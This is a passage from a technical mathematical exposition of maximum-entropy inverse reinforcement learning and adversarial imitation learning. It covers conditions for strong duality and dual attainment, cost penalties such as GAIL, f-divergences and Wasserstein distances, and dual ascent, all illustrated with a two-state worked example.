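With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the gap is at most 0.0201. Letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero proves strong duality for every expert without a minimax theorem. By the earlier bound on the L1 distance, the induced occupancies also approach the expert's whenever the dual value approaches its limit. The cost of an action the expert never takes is $\log(|\mathcal{A}|/\varepsilon)$, which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

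Both numerical experiments in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* have deterministic experts. In one, consumers choose between two service providers by staying or changing. After 80,000 steps of gradient ascent, the recovered policy still stays 6.5% of the time in a state where the expert always changes. The theorem that identifies the optimal policy assumes a parameter at which the gradient is zero. No such parameter exists in this experiment, because the model's features distinguish all eight state-action pairs and a policy that gives every action positive probability cannot match the expert on all of them. The paper also proves that the gradient tends to zero along the iterations, and this can still happen without such a parameter.

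The other experiment concerns machines that grow more infected with malware until their owners repair them. The expert always repairs at a severity of 0.5, but the recovered policy does so only 86% of the time, again after 80,000 steps. The convergence proof assumes that a dual minimiser exists. In this example, matching the expert requires repairing with probability 1 at that severity, which no finite multipliers can produce, so no minimiser exists.

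### Relative interior and the condition for a dual optimum

Slater's condition separates the experts that have a finite cost from those that do not. It uses the relative interior of a set, which contains the points from which you can move a short way in every direction within the set's own flat space without leaving the set. The triangle of occupancy measures in the example lies in a four-dimensional space, so it has no interior in the ordinary sense, but its relative interior is the whole triangle except the edges and corners.

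The condition requires a point in the relative interior of $\mathcal{D}$ that satisfies the matching constraints. Only $\rho_E$ satisfies them, so $\rho_E$ must lie in the relative interior. This holds for the expert that moves to B three times out of four, but not for the expert that always moves to B, whose occupancy measure is the corner (0, 1, 1, 0).

A dual optimum exists only if the expert takes every action with positive probability in every state it visits. Such an expert visits every state that any policy can reach, and its log-policy cost is a dual optimum, whatever positive action probabilities we assign in the unreachable states. If the expert omits an action in a visited state, every finite cost leaves a positive gap between its dual value and the optimal value. Slater's condition is in general only sufficient for dual attainment, but here it is also necessary.

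The entropy creates this obstacle because the slope of $p\log p$, which is $1+\log p$, falls to minus infinity as $p$ approaches zero, and no finite cost can balance an infinite slope. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that any regulariser whose gradient grows without limit near the edge of $\mathcal{D}$ keeps optimal policies off the edge.

Regularisers with finite slopes don't have this effect. Suppose $\tfrac12\sum_a\pi(a|s)^2$ replaces the negative entropy in each state. With a cost of $K$ per step in A, the induced policy in the example then moves to B with probability $\tfrac12+K/4$ until $K=2$. Every $K$ of at least 2 gives probability 1, which matches the deterministic expert exactly. The regulariser is still strictly convex, so the matching result holds in full. But the expert's behaviour no longer determines the cost up to shaping, since $K=2$ and $K=200$ fit equally well. In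 the one-state example of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour with rewards 0 and 2 and no safety rule, an agent with a squared penalty always picks the better action, instead of 88% of the time.

### Estimates that no policy could produce

The results so far assume that the expert's occupancies are known. An estimate from recordings of the expert can violate the flow constraints. If it does, no policy has the estimated occupancies, so the primal problem has no solution.

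Suppose the only recording of the expert that always heads for B stops after three steps: switch in A, stay in B, stay in B. Adding up the discounted visits gives the estimate $\hat\rho=(0, 1, 0.75, 0)$. This violates the flow constraint for B, whose left side is 0.75 and whose right side is $\tfrac12(1+0.75)=0.875$. Random transitions also lead to violations, for example when an action that leads to a state half the time does so in six recordings out of ten.

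Write $e(s)$ for the left side of the flow constraint for state $s$ minus the right side, both evaluated at $\hat\rho$. Potential shaping turns any such error into an unbounded dual function. Let $c_h$ be the cost that shaping with a potential $h$ adds. Every real policy has the expected cost $\sum_sp_0(s)h(s)$ under it, but the estimate gives the expert an expected cost of

$$\sum_{s,a}c_h(s,a)\,\hat\rho(s,a)=\sum_s\big(p_0(s)+e(s)\big)h(s).$$

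Adding $\lambda c_h$ to any cost $c$ therefore changes the dual value by the difference:

$$g(c+\lambda c_h)=g(c)-\lambda\sum_se(s)h(s).$$

With $h=-e$, the last term becomes $+\lambda\sum_se(s)^2$, which grows without bound as $\lambda$ increases. Shaping never changes the induced policy, so the policy is the same for every $\lambda$.

In the example, $e(A)=0$ and $e(B)=-1/8$. Taking $h(A)=0$ and $h(B)=1$ gives a shaping cost whose expected value is 0 under every policy and −1/8 under the estimated expert. Starting from zero cost, adding this shaping cost scaled by $\lambda=100$ raises the dual value from −1.39 to 11.11, far above the true primal value of 0. The induced policy still chooses its two actions with equal probability, so the higher dual value does not mean the policy has improved.

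Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe the same failure from the primal side. With unrestricted rewards, their measure of mismatch is zero if the learner's occupancies equal the estimate and infinite otherwise. They get guarantees for finite data by bounding the rewards.

Maximum likelihood doesn't have this problem. When the estimate satisfies the flow constraints, the dual function equals the log-likelihood of the expert's actions. When it doesn't, the two differ:

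$$\sum_{s,a}\hat\rho(s,a)\log\pi_c(a|s)=g(c)+\sum_se(s)V(s).$$

Adding a shaping cost changes the two terms on the right by opposite amounts, so the log-likelihood stays the same. The log-likelihood is at most zero because probabilities are at most 1. In the example, maximising it drives the policy towards always heading for B, which is also the policy given by normalising $\hat\rho$ in each visited state. Again, no finite cost reaches the maximum, but the induced policies now approach the right one.

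### Policy classes that are not convex

The minimax theorem and the uniqueness argument both require a convex set of occupancy measures. The occupancy measures of all policies form such a set, but a neural network with a fixed architecture can represent only some policies, and the average of two of their occupancy measures may not belong to any policy the network can represent.

For instance, suppose a network outputs a probability $p$ of moving to B but receives no information about the current state. Its occupancies, in the usual order, are

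$$\big((2-p)(1-p),\;(2-p)p,\;p^2,\;p(1-p)\big).$$

As $p$ varies, these points trace a curve through the triangle. Now let switching in B cost $4\log3\approx4.39$ and everything else cost nothing. With $\mathcal{H}(p)$ for the entropy of a choice between two actions with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the training objective for this network is

$$-2\mathcal{H}(p)+4.39\,p(1-p).$$

It has two equally low points, at $p=1/4$ and $p=3/4$, where its value is about −0.301. Between them it rises to −0.288, at $p=1/2$.

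For the earlier expert, with $p=3/4$, the dual value at this cost is −1.1247, which is minus the expert's causal entropy. The cost is therefore a dual optimum for the restricted class, and strong duality holds. But the policy with $p=1/4$, which moves to A as often as the expert moves to B, ties with the expert at this cost, so the training step may return it instead. If all policies were available, strict convexity would rule out this tie. The expert's log-policy cost avoids the tie even in the restricted class, because it makes the expert better than every other policy, inside or outside the class. However, the inference step is not guaranteed to return this cost.

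There is a duality gap if the expert's occupancies are the average of those for $p=1/4$ and $p=3/4$, which is (13/16, 11/16, 5/16, 3/16). This expert moves to B with probability 11/24 from A and 5/8 from B, which the network cannot represent. The primal problem therefore has no solution within the class, and its value is infinite by convention. The dual function is at most −1.1247, because for any cost the Lagrangians of the two network policies average −1.1247, so at least one is no higher than that. The cost of 4.39 for switching in B attains this bound. Training on that cost returns either $p=1/4$ or $p=3/4$, and the occupancies of each are an L1 distance of 1 from the expert's. An agent that picked one of the two policies at random at the start of each run would match the expert's occupancies, but the network cannot do this either.

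Kamoutsi and colleagues keep the problem convex by giving the occupancies themselves a simple form, as weighted averages of a few fixed distributions over state-action pairs. These tables form a convex set but may violate the flow constraints. The policy obtained by normalising such a table then has different occupancies from the table. If $e$ again denotes the flow errors, the argument that proved uniqueness for a fixed policy shows how large the difference can be:

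$$\sum_{s,a}|x(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s|e(s)|.$$

The table (0.1, 0, 1.9, 0) shows that the bound is tight. It puts nearly all its weight on B but none on switching in A, so the normalised policy never leaves A and has occupancies (2, 0, 0, 0). The L1 distance between the table and these occupancies is 3.8, which equals the bound. To exclude such cases, Kamoutsi and colleagues assume that their value-function features are rich enough to detect every violation of the flow constraints. Under this assumption, an approximate saddle point with good enough features yields a policy close to the best one.

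### Infinite state and action spaces

With finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, $\mathcal{D}$ is closed and bounded in a finite-dimensional space, so it is compact, meaning that every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point in the set. The proof needs compactness to apply the minimax theorem and to ensure that the training step has a solution.

With infinitely many actions, that solution may not exist. An agent that chooses evenly among $n$ actions has an entropy of $\log n$ per step. If $n$ is unbounded, no policy has the highest entropy, and the dual function at zero cost is minus infinity.

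Ho and Ermon restrict their theory to finite spaces to avoid these compactness questions, although they run their algorithm in continuous environments. Jarboui and Perchet (2021), in *A Generalised Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, allow the state and action spaces to be compact subsets of Euclidean space, such as a closed interval, with transition probabilities and costs that vary continuously. In their proof, they infer that the set of occupancy measures is compact because it is closed, but they do not specify the notion of convergence.

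The choice of topology matters in infinite dimensions. For example, suppose each distribution in a sequence puts all its probability on a single point, first 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. Any two of these distributions are at an L1 distance of 2, so no subsequence converges in that distance. The sequence does converge weakly to the distribution concentrated at 0, since weak convergence requires only that the average of every continuous function converges.

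The proof still works with weak convergence. On a compact space, the measures with a given total mass form a weakly compact set. If the transition probabilities are continuous, limits of occupancy measures still satisfy the flow constraints. The negative causal entropy at a limit is never higher than the limit of its values, which is all the continuity that Sion's theorem requires. Continuous costs also distinguish any two measures, so the matching constraints still force the induced occupancy measure to equal the expert's.

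With continuous actions, dual attainment is harder to satisfy because the log-policy cost uses the expert's probability density. This cost is finite and continuous only if the density is continuous and always positive. A deterministic expert also causes a more serious problem than before. A Gaussian distribution over actions with standard deviation $\sigma$ has entropy $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, which is about −3.2 at $\sigma=0.01$ and falls without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks. An expert that takes one exact action in each state therefore has an infinite primal value, and by strong duality the dual function is unbounded.

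### Other ways of weighting time

Discounting keeps the totals finite. It also makes each visit count $\gamma$ times as much as it would have one step earlier, which we used to derive the flow constraints. With other weights, the average of two occupancy measures might not be the occupancy measure of any stationary policy.

Suppose a run in the two-state example lasts two steps, without discounting. One policy never leaves A, and another leaves at once. Averaging their occupancies gives one visit in which the agent stays in A and half a visit in which it switches, so a stationary policy would have to switch with probability 1/3 to match this. But under that policy the agent visits A $1+2/3$ times on average, instead of 1.5. A policy that can change between steps can match the averaged occupancy, which is why theories of finite-length tasks usually use time-dependent policies.

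Jarboui and Perchet's main proposal has the same problem. They object that discounting gives little weight to the distant future, so a learner can match the expert early and diverge later. They propose matching visits counted from a random later time as well as from the start. They argue that the duality result still holds if the delay before that later time has a geometric distribution, because the new occupancies still form a convex set.

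The two-state example contradicts this. If the delay decays at the same rate as the discount, by half per step, then a visit at step $n$ counts $(n+1)/2^n$, up to a constant, and the weights sum to 4. The policy that never leaves A has a weighted total of 4 for staying in A. The policy that moves to B and stays there has 1 for switching in A and 3 for staying in B. Averaging the two gives 2 for staying in A, 0.5 for switching in A and 1.5 for staying in B. A stationary policy with these totals would have to switch in A with probability 0.2, but its weighted total in A would then be 2.78, not 2.5. The set of totals that stationary policies can achieve is therefore not convex, so the minimax step is not justified for them. The ordinary discounted case, without the delay, is unaffected.

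An average-cost criterion does not discount future costs. The long-run fraction of time spent on each state-action pair replaces the occupancy measure, and the flow constraints require only that the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it. The table that assigns 1/2 to staying in A and 1/2 to staying in B satisfies these constraints. Normalising it gives the policy that never moves, but if this policy starts in A, it spends all its time there. The correspondence between tables and policies no longer holds, because the policy's long-run behaviour depends on where it starts.

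*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* excludes such cases by assuming ergodicity, meaning that under any given policy, the agent's long-run distribution over states doesn't depend on where it starts. This is a strong requirement, and the paper's own malware example violates it. A policy that repairs machines only at severity 0 keeps a clean machine clean forever, but lets any infected machine deteriorate to severity 0.9 and stay there.

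The paper's matching problem for that example is still convex, because it fixes the long-run distribution over states at the expert's. Causal entropy then equals the ordinary entropy of the table plus a linear term, so it is strictly concave even without the flow constraints. The fractions sum to 1, so the set of possible tables is compact, and Sion's theorem rules out a duality gap.

The soft recursion also needs a replacement for $\gamma$, because iterating it may not converge otherwise. For its more flexible reward model, the paper assumes that every action in every state leads to each state $y$ with probability at least $\xi(y)$, where the $\xi(y)$ sum to a number strictly between 0 and 1. Subtracting them from the transition probabilities leaves weights that sum to $\kappa=1-\sum_y\xi(y)$. The subtracted part adds the same constant to every action's value, so it doesn't affect the policy,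 and $\kappa$ acts as the discount factor in the remaining recursion. In the consumer example, the next state is chosen uniformly at random with probability 0.2, so each of the four states has probability at least 0.05 and $\kappa$ is 0.8.

| Condition | Role in the proof | Failure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly convex regulariser, such as negative entropy | Makes the minimiser at the recovered cost unique | The zero cost is a dual optimum, and every policy is optimal for it |
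| With entropy, an expert that takes every action in every state it visits | Ensures that a finite cost attains the best dual value | There is no cost to recover, and matching holds only in the limit |
| Expert occupancies that satisfy the flow constraints | Gives the primal problem a solution | The dual is unbounded, and its value can rise while the policy stays the same |
| A convex set of learner occupancies | Lets the maximum and minimum change places, and rules out ties | A policy unlike the expert's can tie with it, or a duality gap opens |
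| Finite spaces, or compact ones with continuous transitions and costs | Makes the set of occupancy measures compact | The training step may have no solution |
| Geometric discounting, or ergodicity under average cost | Links each table to one stationary policy | A table can satisfy the flow constraints without describing its own normalised policy |

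## How penalties on the cost replace exact matching with approximate matching

In a large environment, a finite set of demonstrations contains no visits to most state-action pairs. As Ho and Ermon point out, a learner that matched the recorded frequencies exactly could never visit those pairs. They therefore subtract a penalty $\psi(c)$ from the dual function $g(c)$, so that inference becomes

$$\max_c\; g(c)-\psi(c).$$

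The cost regulariser $\psi$ is a convex function of the whole cost table and may be infinite for costs it excludes. It determines how the learner trades off occupancy mismatch against entropy.

### The convex conjugate

The convex conjugate of a function $f$ is

$$f^*(x)=\sup_y\;\Big(\sum_i x_iy_i-f(y)\Big).$$

Three one-variable cases cover most of what follows. If $f$ is zero everywhere, $f^*$ is zero at $x=0$ and infinite elsewhere. If $f$ is zero for $|y|\le B$ and infinite elsewhere, $f^*(x)=B|x|$, which has a kink at zero. If $f(y)=\alpha y^2$, the maximizing $y$ is $x/(2\alpha)$ and $f^*(x)=x^2/(4\alpha)$, which is smooth at zero. Taking the conjugate twice returns the original function if that function is convex and closed, where closed means that its value at a limit point never exceeds the limit of its values.

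### The general theorem

Ho and Ermon prove that inferring a cost with the penalty and then training a policy on it solves

$$\min_\pi\; -H(\pi)+\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E).$$

The proof adds the penalty to the Lagrangian:

$$\bar L_\psi(\rho,c)=-\bar H(\rho)-\psi(c)+\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\big(\rho(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big).$$

For a fixed occupancy measure $\rho$, the supremum over $c$ is $-\bar H(\rho)+\psi^*(\rho-\rho_E)$, by the definition of the conjugate. The matching problem minimizes this supremum over $\rho$. For a fixed cost $c$, the minimum over $\rho$ is $g(c)-\psi(c)$, and the inference step maximizes this minimum over $c$.

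The minimax theorem makes these two values equal, because $\mathcal D$ is convex and compact and $\bar L_\psi$ is convex in $\rho$ and concave in $c$. Let $\tilde c$ be the recovered cost and $\rho_A$ a solution of the matching problem. Then

$$\min_{\rho\in\mathcal D}\bar L_\psi(\rho,\tilde c)\;\le\;\bar L_\psi(\rho_A,\tilde c)\;\le\;\sup_c\bar L_\psi(\rho_A,c).$$

The two ends are equal, so $\rho_A$ minimises the Lagrangian at $\tilde c$. The training step minimises the same function, which has only one minimiser because $-\bar H$ is strictly convex. Training therefore returns $\rho_A$.

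As in the unpenalised case, the proof assumes that some cost attains the maximum in the inference step. It does not use the flow constraints for $\rho_E$, so the theorem also holds for an estimate of $\rho_E$ that no policy could produce.

### Cost classes and worst-case excess cost

A constant penalty gives the wall, and with it exact matching. Now let $\psi$ be the indicator of a convex class $\mathcal C$ of costs, equal to zero inside the class and infinite outside. Its conjugate is

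$$\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)=\sup_{c\in\mathcal C}\;\big(\mathbb E_\pi[c]-\mathbb E_{\pi_E}[c]\big),$$

the most by which the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's under any cost in the class. Minimising this quantity is apprenticeship learning, here with an entropy bonus.

Feature matching is the case where the costs are linear combinations $\sum_iw_if_i$ of features $f_i$, with the Euclidean length of $w$ at most 1. The learner's excess cost over the expert is largest when $w$ points along the difference in their expected feature totals, and this maximum equals the length of that difference. If the weights may be arbitrarily large, the conjugate is again zero when the expected totals agree and infinite otherwise, so the totals must match exactly.

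If the weights on the basis costs are non-negative and sum to 1, the result is the criterion behind MWAL and LPAL. This criterion is negative if the learner does better than the expert on every basis cost. A class of costs closed under negation gives a distance-like measure instead, as Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues (2019) point out in *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*. For example, the class of all costs with $|c(s,a)|\le B$ gives $B$ times the L1 distance between the occupancy measures.

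### From logistic loss to the GAIL penalty

A small class of costs may contain none that explains the expert's behavior. For their algorithm GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that allows a much larger set of costs and adapts to the data. They derived it from the problem of classifying state-action pairs as the learner's or the expert's.

Suppose a classifier gives each pair a score $u$, with high scores for the learner's pairs. A convex, strictly decreasing loss function $\phi$ charges $\phi(u)$ when the pair came from the learner and $\phi(-u)$ when it came from the expert. The lowest achievable total loss is

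$$R_\phi=\sum_{s,a}\min_u\big[\rho_\pi(s,a)\phi(u)+\rho_E(s,a)\phi(-u)\big].$$

A high $R_\phi$ means that even the best classifier cannot distinguish the two well. The penalty should therefore have $-R_\phi$ as its conjugate. Substituting $c=-\phi(u)$ gives

$$-R_\phi=\sum_{s,a}\max_c\Big[(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)\,c-\rho_E\,q_\phi(c)\Big],\qquad q_\phi(c)=-c+\phi\big(-\phi^{-1}(-c)\big).$$

This is the conjugate of $\psi(c)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\,q_\phi(c(s,a))$, which is convex because $\phi$ is convex and decreasing.

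For the logistic loss $\phi(u)=\log(1+e^{-u})$, the formula reduces to

$$q(c)=-c-\log(1-e^c)\quad\text{for } c<0,$$

with an infinite penalty for other costs. Writing $D=e^c$, which is also the probability $1/(1+e^{-u})$ that the classifier assigns to "learner", gives

$$\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)=\sum_{s,a}\max_{0<D<1}\big[\rho_\pi\log D+\rho_E\log(1-D)\big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $D=\rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi+\rho_E)$. With $m$ for the average of the two occupancy measures, substitution gives

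$$\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)=\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\|m)+\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\|m)-\frac{2\log2}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first two terms add up to the Jensen–Shannon divergence as Ho and Ermon define it, and the last is a constant. Other authors define the divergence as half that sum. For example, *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) writes the same kind of objective as $-\log4$ plus twice the divergence, for distributions that sum to 1.

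The function $q$ is lowest at $c=-\log2$, where $D=1/2$. It rises without limit as $c$ approaches zero, and roughly in proportion to $|c|$ when $c$ is very negative. A cost table equal to $-\log2$ everywhere therefore has the lowest penalty, and any table that assigns different costs to the pairs the expert uses has a higher one.

### Other f-divergences

Swapping the learner and the expert in $R_\phi$ only changes the sign of $u$, so the classification construction gives only symmetric measures of mismatch. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, give a penalty for the general case. An f-divergence has the form

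$$D_f(\rho_\pi\|\rho_E)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_E\,f\!\left(\frac{\rho_\pi}{\rho_E}\right),$$

for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. Their penalty is $\psi(c)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_E\,(f^*(c)-c)$. In its conjugate the terms $\rho_Ec$ cancel, leaving $\rho_\pi c-\rho_Ef^*(c)$ to maximise at each pair. By the definition of the double conjugate, the maximum is $\rho_Ef(\rho_\pi/\rho_E)$. Where $f$ is differentiable, the maximising cost is $f'(\rho_\pi/\rho_E)$, which is high where the learner goes more often than the expert.

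Choosing $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\|\rho_E)$, and $f(t)=-\log t$ gives the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\|\rho_\pi)$. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) lists a squared penalty $\alpha c^2$ as the source of the $\chi^2$ divergence. The squares must be averaged over the expert's visits, since a plain sum over all state-action pairs gives the squared Euclidean distance instead.

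The theorem also covers the forward KL divergence, but Ghasemipour and colleagues found that they could not use their general algorithm, f-MAX, for it and built a separate method. *f-GAIL* (2020) learns the divergence from the demonstrations instead of fixing $f$ in advance.

Some of these methods leave out the entropy term, which makes the last step of the proof fail. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that the algorithm AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) minimises the reverse KL divergence alone. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) similarly arrives at GAIL's objective without entropy. If the expert's occupancy measure is known exactly, minimising such a divergence over policies still recovers it. But if the expert uses every state-action pair, the cost at the solution is the constant $f'(1)$, and every policy is optimal for a constant cost. Training a new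 policy on the final cost would therefore not recover the expert's policy, so the policy must come from minimising the divergence.

Xiao and colleagues object that GAIL's classifier ends at 0.5 everywhere and so gives no usable cost. This objection holds when the entropy weight is zero, but with a positive weight, the final cost is constant only if the expert is as random as possible.

### Optimal transport

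An f-divergence compares the two occupancy measures one pair at a time, without accounting for how similar different pairs are. Optimal transport instead measures the minimum total cost of turning one occupancy measure into the other by moving weight between pairs, where moving one unit from $x$ to $y$ has cost $d(x,y)$.

If $d$ is a metric, the lowest total is the 1-Wasserstein distance. By a classical duality result, this distance equals the worst-case excess cost over all 1-Lipschitz costs, which are those whose values at $x$ and $y$ differ by at most $d(x,y)$. The penalty framework therefore already covers this case, with the indicator of the 1-Lipschitz class as the penalty.

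For other transport costs, such as squared distance, the dual has two functions, one averaged over the learner's visits and one over the expert's, with $u(x)+v(y)\le d(x,y)$. There is no longer a single cost table multiplying $\rho_\pi-\rho_E$. Xiao and colleagues solve this by working backwards. They start with the transport distance $W$ and define the penalty as its conjugate:

$$\psi(c)=\sup_{\rho\in\mathcal D}\;\Big(\sum_{s,a}c\,(\rho-\rho_E)-W(\rho,\rho_E)\Big).$$

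Since $W$ is convex and closed in $\rho$, it equals its second conjugate, so the theorem applies. The same construction turns any closed convex measure of mismatch into a penalty, though evaluating that penalty may require solving another optimisation problem.

Many methods, including the one in *Imitation Learning with Sinkhorn Distances* (2020), smooth the transport problem with a separate entropy term to make it faster to solve. In *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) warn that the smoothed quantity is biased and keeps changing the policy even when the distributions already match. Subtracting half of each distribution's smoothed distance to itself corrects the bias. But subtraction does not always preserve convexity, so applying the theorem to the corrected version requires a separate proof.

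Offline methods, which cannot interact with the environment, change the derivation further. *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2024) optimises the transport plan and the learner's occupancies together, with multipliers on the flow constraints. It replaces causal entropy with two divergence terms, one on the plan and one that keeps the learner close to a fixed dataset. Its transport cost can be any function of two states, whereas methods based on Lipschitz costs usually enforce the Lipschitz constraint with a gradient penalty that assumes Euclidean distance.

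*Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (Chu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar objective from earlier work, minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\|\rho_E)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\|\rho_U)$, where $\rho_U$ is the occupancy measure of a mixed-quality dataset. The objective is strictly convex in $\rho_\pi$, so the multipliers again determine a unique solution. The second term pulls the learner towards the dataset, as causal entropy pulls it towards random behaviour.

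### When the induced policy still equals the expert's

The gradient of the dual function at cost $c$ is $\rho_c-\rho_E$, where $\rho_c$ is the occupancy measure of the induced policy. If the penalty is differentiable, the first-order condition for the recovered cost $\tilde c$ is therefore

$$\rho_{\tilde c}(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)=\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial c(s,a)}(\tilde c).$$

The remaining mismatch at each state-action pair equals the slope of $\psi$ at $\tilde c$ with respect to that pair's cost. The mismatch is zero everywhere only if $\tilde c$ minimises $\psi$ and is also a dual optimum of the unpenalised problem. The same condition applies when $\psi$ has corners, because at $\rho=\rho_E$ the Lagrangian depends on the cost only through $-\psi(c)$.

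For an indicator penalty, every cost in the class minimises $\psi$. The induced policy then equals the expert's if and only if the class contains an unpenalised dual optimum. If the class contains one, that optimum has the highest dual value of any cost, so any cost $\tilde c$ that inference selects from the class must have the same value. Conversely, if the induced policy matches the expert's, the gradient is zero at $\tilde c$, so $\tilde c$ is an unpenalised dual optimum.

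In the two-state example, take the class of costs that charge $K$ per step in A and nothing in B, with $|K|\le B$. The matching problem is then

$$\min_\pi\;-H(\pi)+B\,\big|\rho_\pi(A)-1.25\big|.$$

The expert's dual optimum in this family is $K=\log9\approx2.197$. With $B=1$, inference stops at $K=1$, and the induced policy moves to B with probability 0.622 instead of 0.75. With any $B$ of at least $\log9$, the match is exact because the kink in the penalty is steep enough to outweigh the entropy term.

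For the class of all costs between $-B$ and $B$, the threshold is lower. Subtracting a constant from the log-policy cost leaves values of $\pm\tfrac12\log3\approx\pm0.549$, and no potential shaping narrows that range. An L1 penalty with weight $B$ therefore gives exact matching when $B\ge\tfrac12\log3$. Ho and Ermon note that scaling up the class weakens the entropy term relative to the mismatch, and that entropy disappears from the objective in the limit. In this example, the policy already equals the expert's at $B\approx0.549$, while the entropy term is still in the objective.

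If $\psi^*$ is differentiable at zero mismatch, its gradient there is the only cost that can minimise $\psi$. If $\psi^*$ is also lowest there, the gradient is the same number at every state-action pair, because moving a little weight from one pair to another cannot change $\psi^*$ to first order. For an f-divergence, this number is $f'(1)$. Under a constant cost, the training step only maximises entropy. So for any positive entropy weight, the learner matches the expert only if the expert has maximum causal entropy.

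The GAIL penalty shows how large the effect can be. The learner minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus $\lambda H(\pi)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the policy's entropy $H(\pi)$. Solving the first-order conditions numerically for the two-state expert gives the following results.

| Mismatch penalty | Entropy weight | Probability of switching in A | Probability of staying in B |
|---|---|---|---|
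| L1 distance, weight 0.6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

In the last row, the learner's L1 distance from the expert is 0.60. The recovered cost is $\log\big(\rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi+\rho_E)\big)$. In A, it is −0.44 for staying and −0.75 for switching, and in B, it is −0.93 for staying and −0.58 for switching. These values distinguish the actions, but they describe the more random learner, not the expert.

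### Finite costs and noisy estimates

A suitable penalty makes the matching approximate, but it gives a finite cost for a deterministic expert. The dual function is continuous, so it attains a maximum on any closed and bounded class of costs. A penalty that grows faster than linearly also guarantees a maximum. For the expert that always heads for B, with a cost of $K$ per step in A, a penalty of $0.005K^2$ moves the maximizing $K$ from infinity to about 5.6. The induced policy then moves to B with probability 0.94.

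With the GAIL penalty, the best cost at a state-action pair the expert never uses is zero. Ho and Ermon's formula allows only negative costs, so strictly speaking inference still has no maximum. Allowing a cost of zero at the unused pairs restores the maximum, and the best costs at the other pairs are finite.

The second benefit is that the penalised inference objective can stay bounded when the occupancy table is estimated from data. By weak duality, the objective is at most $-H(\pi)+\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\hat\rho)$ for every policy $\pi$, where $\hat\rho$ is the estimated table, so it is bounded above whenever some policy has a finite mismatch penalty. Exact matching fails this condition for every infeasible estimate. Whether the other penalties meet it depends on how heavily they penalise visits to state-action pairs missing from the data.

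| Restriction or penalty on the cost | Measure of mismatch | Charge for visiting an unseen pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | Exact equality | Infinite |
| Absolute value at most $B$ | $B$ times L1 distance | $B$ per discounted visit |
| 1-Lipschitz | 1-Wasserstein distance | Depends on the distance from the expert's pairs |
| Squares averaged over the expert's visits | $\chi^2$ divergence | Infinite |
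| $f^*(c)-c$ with $f(t)=t\log t$ | Reverse KL divergence | Infinite |
| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon divergence | $\log2$ per discounted visit |

The $\chi^2$ and reverse KL divergences thus keep the feature of exact matching that Ho and Ermon wanted to avoid. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite, but it penalizes an unseen pair next to the expert's path as much as one far away. The Wasserstein distance takes this distance into account. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two distributions concentrated at distinct points $x$ and $y$, which have a Wasserstein distance of $d(x,y)$ but an infinite KL divergence.

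A cost class also limits how much an error in the estimate can matter. Replacing $\rho_E$ with $\hat\rho$ changes the worst-case excess cost of any policy by at most

$$\sup_{c\in\mathcal C}\Big|\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\big(\hat\rho(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big)\Big|.$$

For feature matching, this is the error in the expected feature totals, which can be small even when the estimates for individual state-action pairs are poor. A larger class of costs gives less protection against noise in the estimate. If the class contains a dual optimum for a feasible but noisy estimate, the learner matches that estimate exactly, including its noise.

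## Algorithms that search for the saddle point

At the saddle point, the policy is optimal for the cost, and no other cost raises the objective. An algorithm that searches for this point has to update both the policy and the cost. Existing methods differ mainly in how far they improve the policy before changing the cost again.

### Dual ascent

Dual ascent finishes the policy update every time. It solves the entropy-regularised reinforcement learning problem for the current cost $c$, then moves the cost along the dual gradient with a step size $\alpha$:

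$$c(s,a)\leftarrow c(s,a)+\alpha\big(\rho_c(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big).$$

In the two-state example with a cost of $K$ per step in A, the update is $K\leftarrow K+\alpha(0.75-p)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $p$ is the induced policy's probability of moving to B. Starting from $K=0$, the first three updates with $\alpha=8$ give 2, 2.15 and 2.19, close to the optimum of 2.197. With $\alpha=40$, they give 10, 0.27 and 8.93, and $K$ keeps overshooting.

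The dual function is concave and its gradient changes at a bounded rate, so every update with a small enough fixed step increases the function until the gradient is zero. The costs converge to a dual optimum if one exists. The earlier bound on occupancy mismatch then applies to the latest induced policy, so averaging over iterations is unnecessary.

Ho and Ermon point out that older inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, which run reinforcement learning in an inner loop, are a form of dual ascent. Dual ascent works well when minimising the Lagrangian takes little computation, but here each minimisation requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem.

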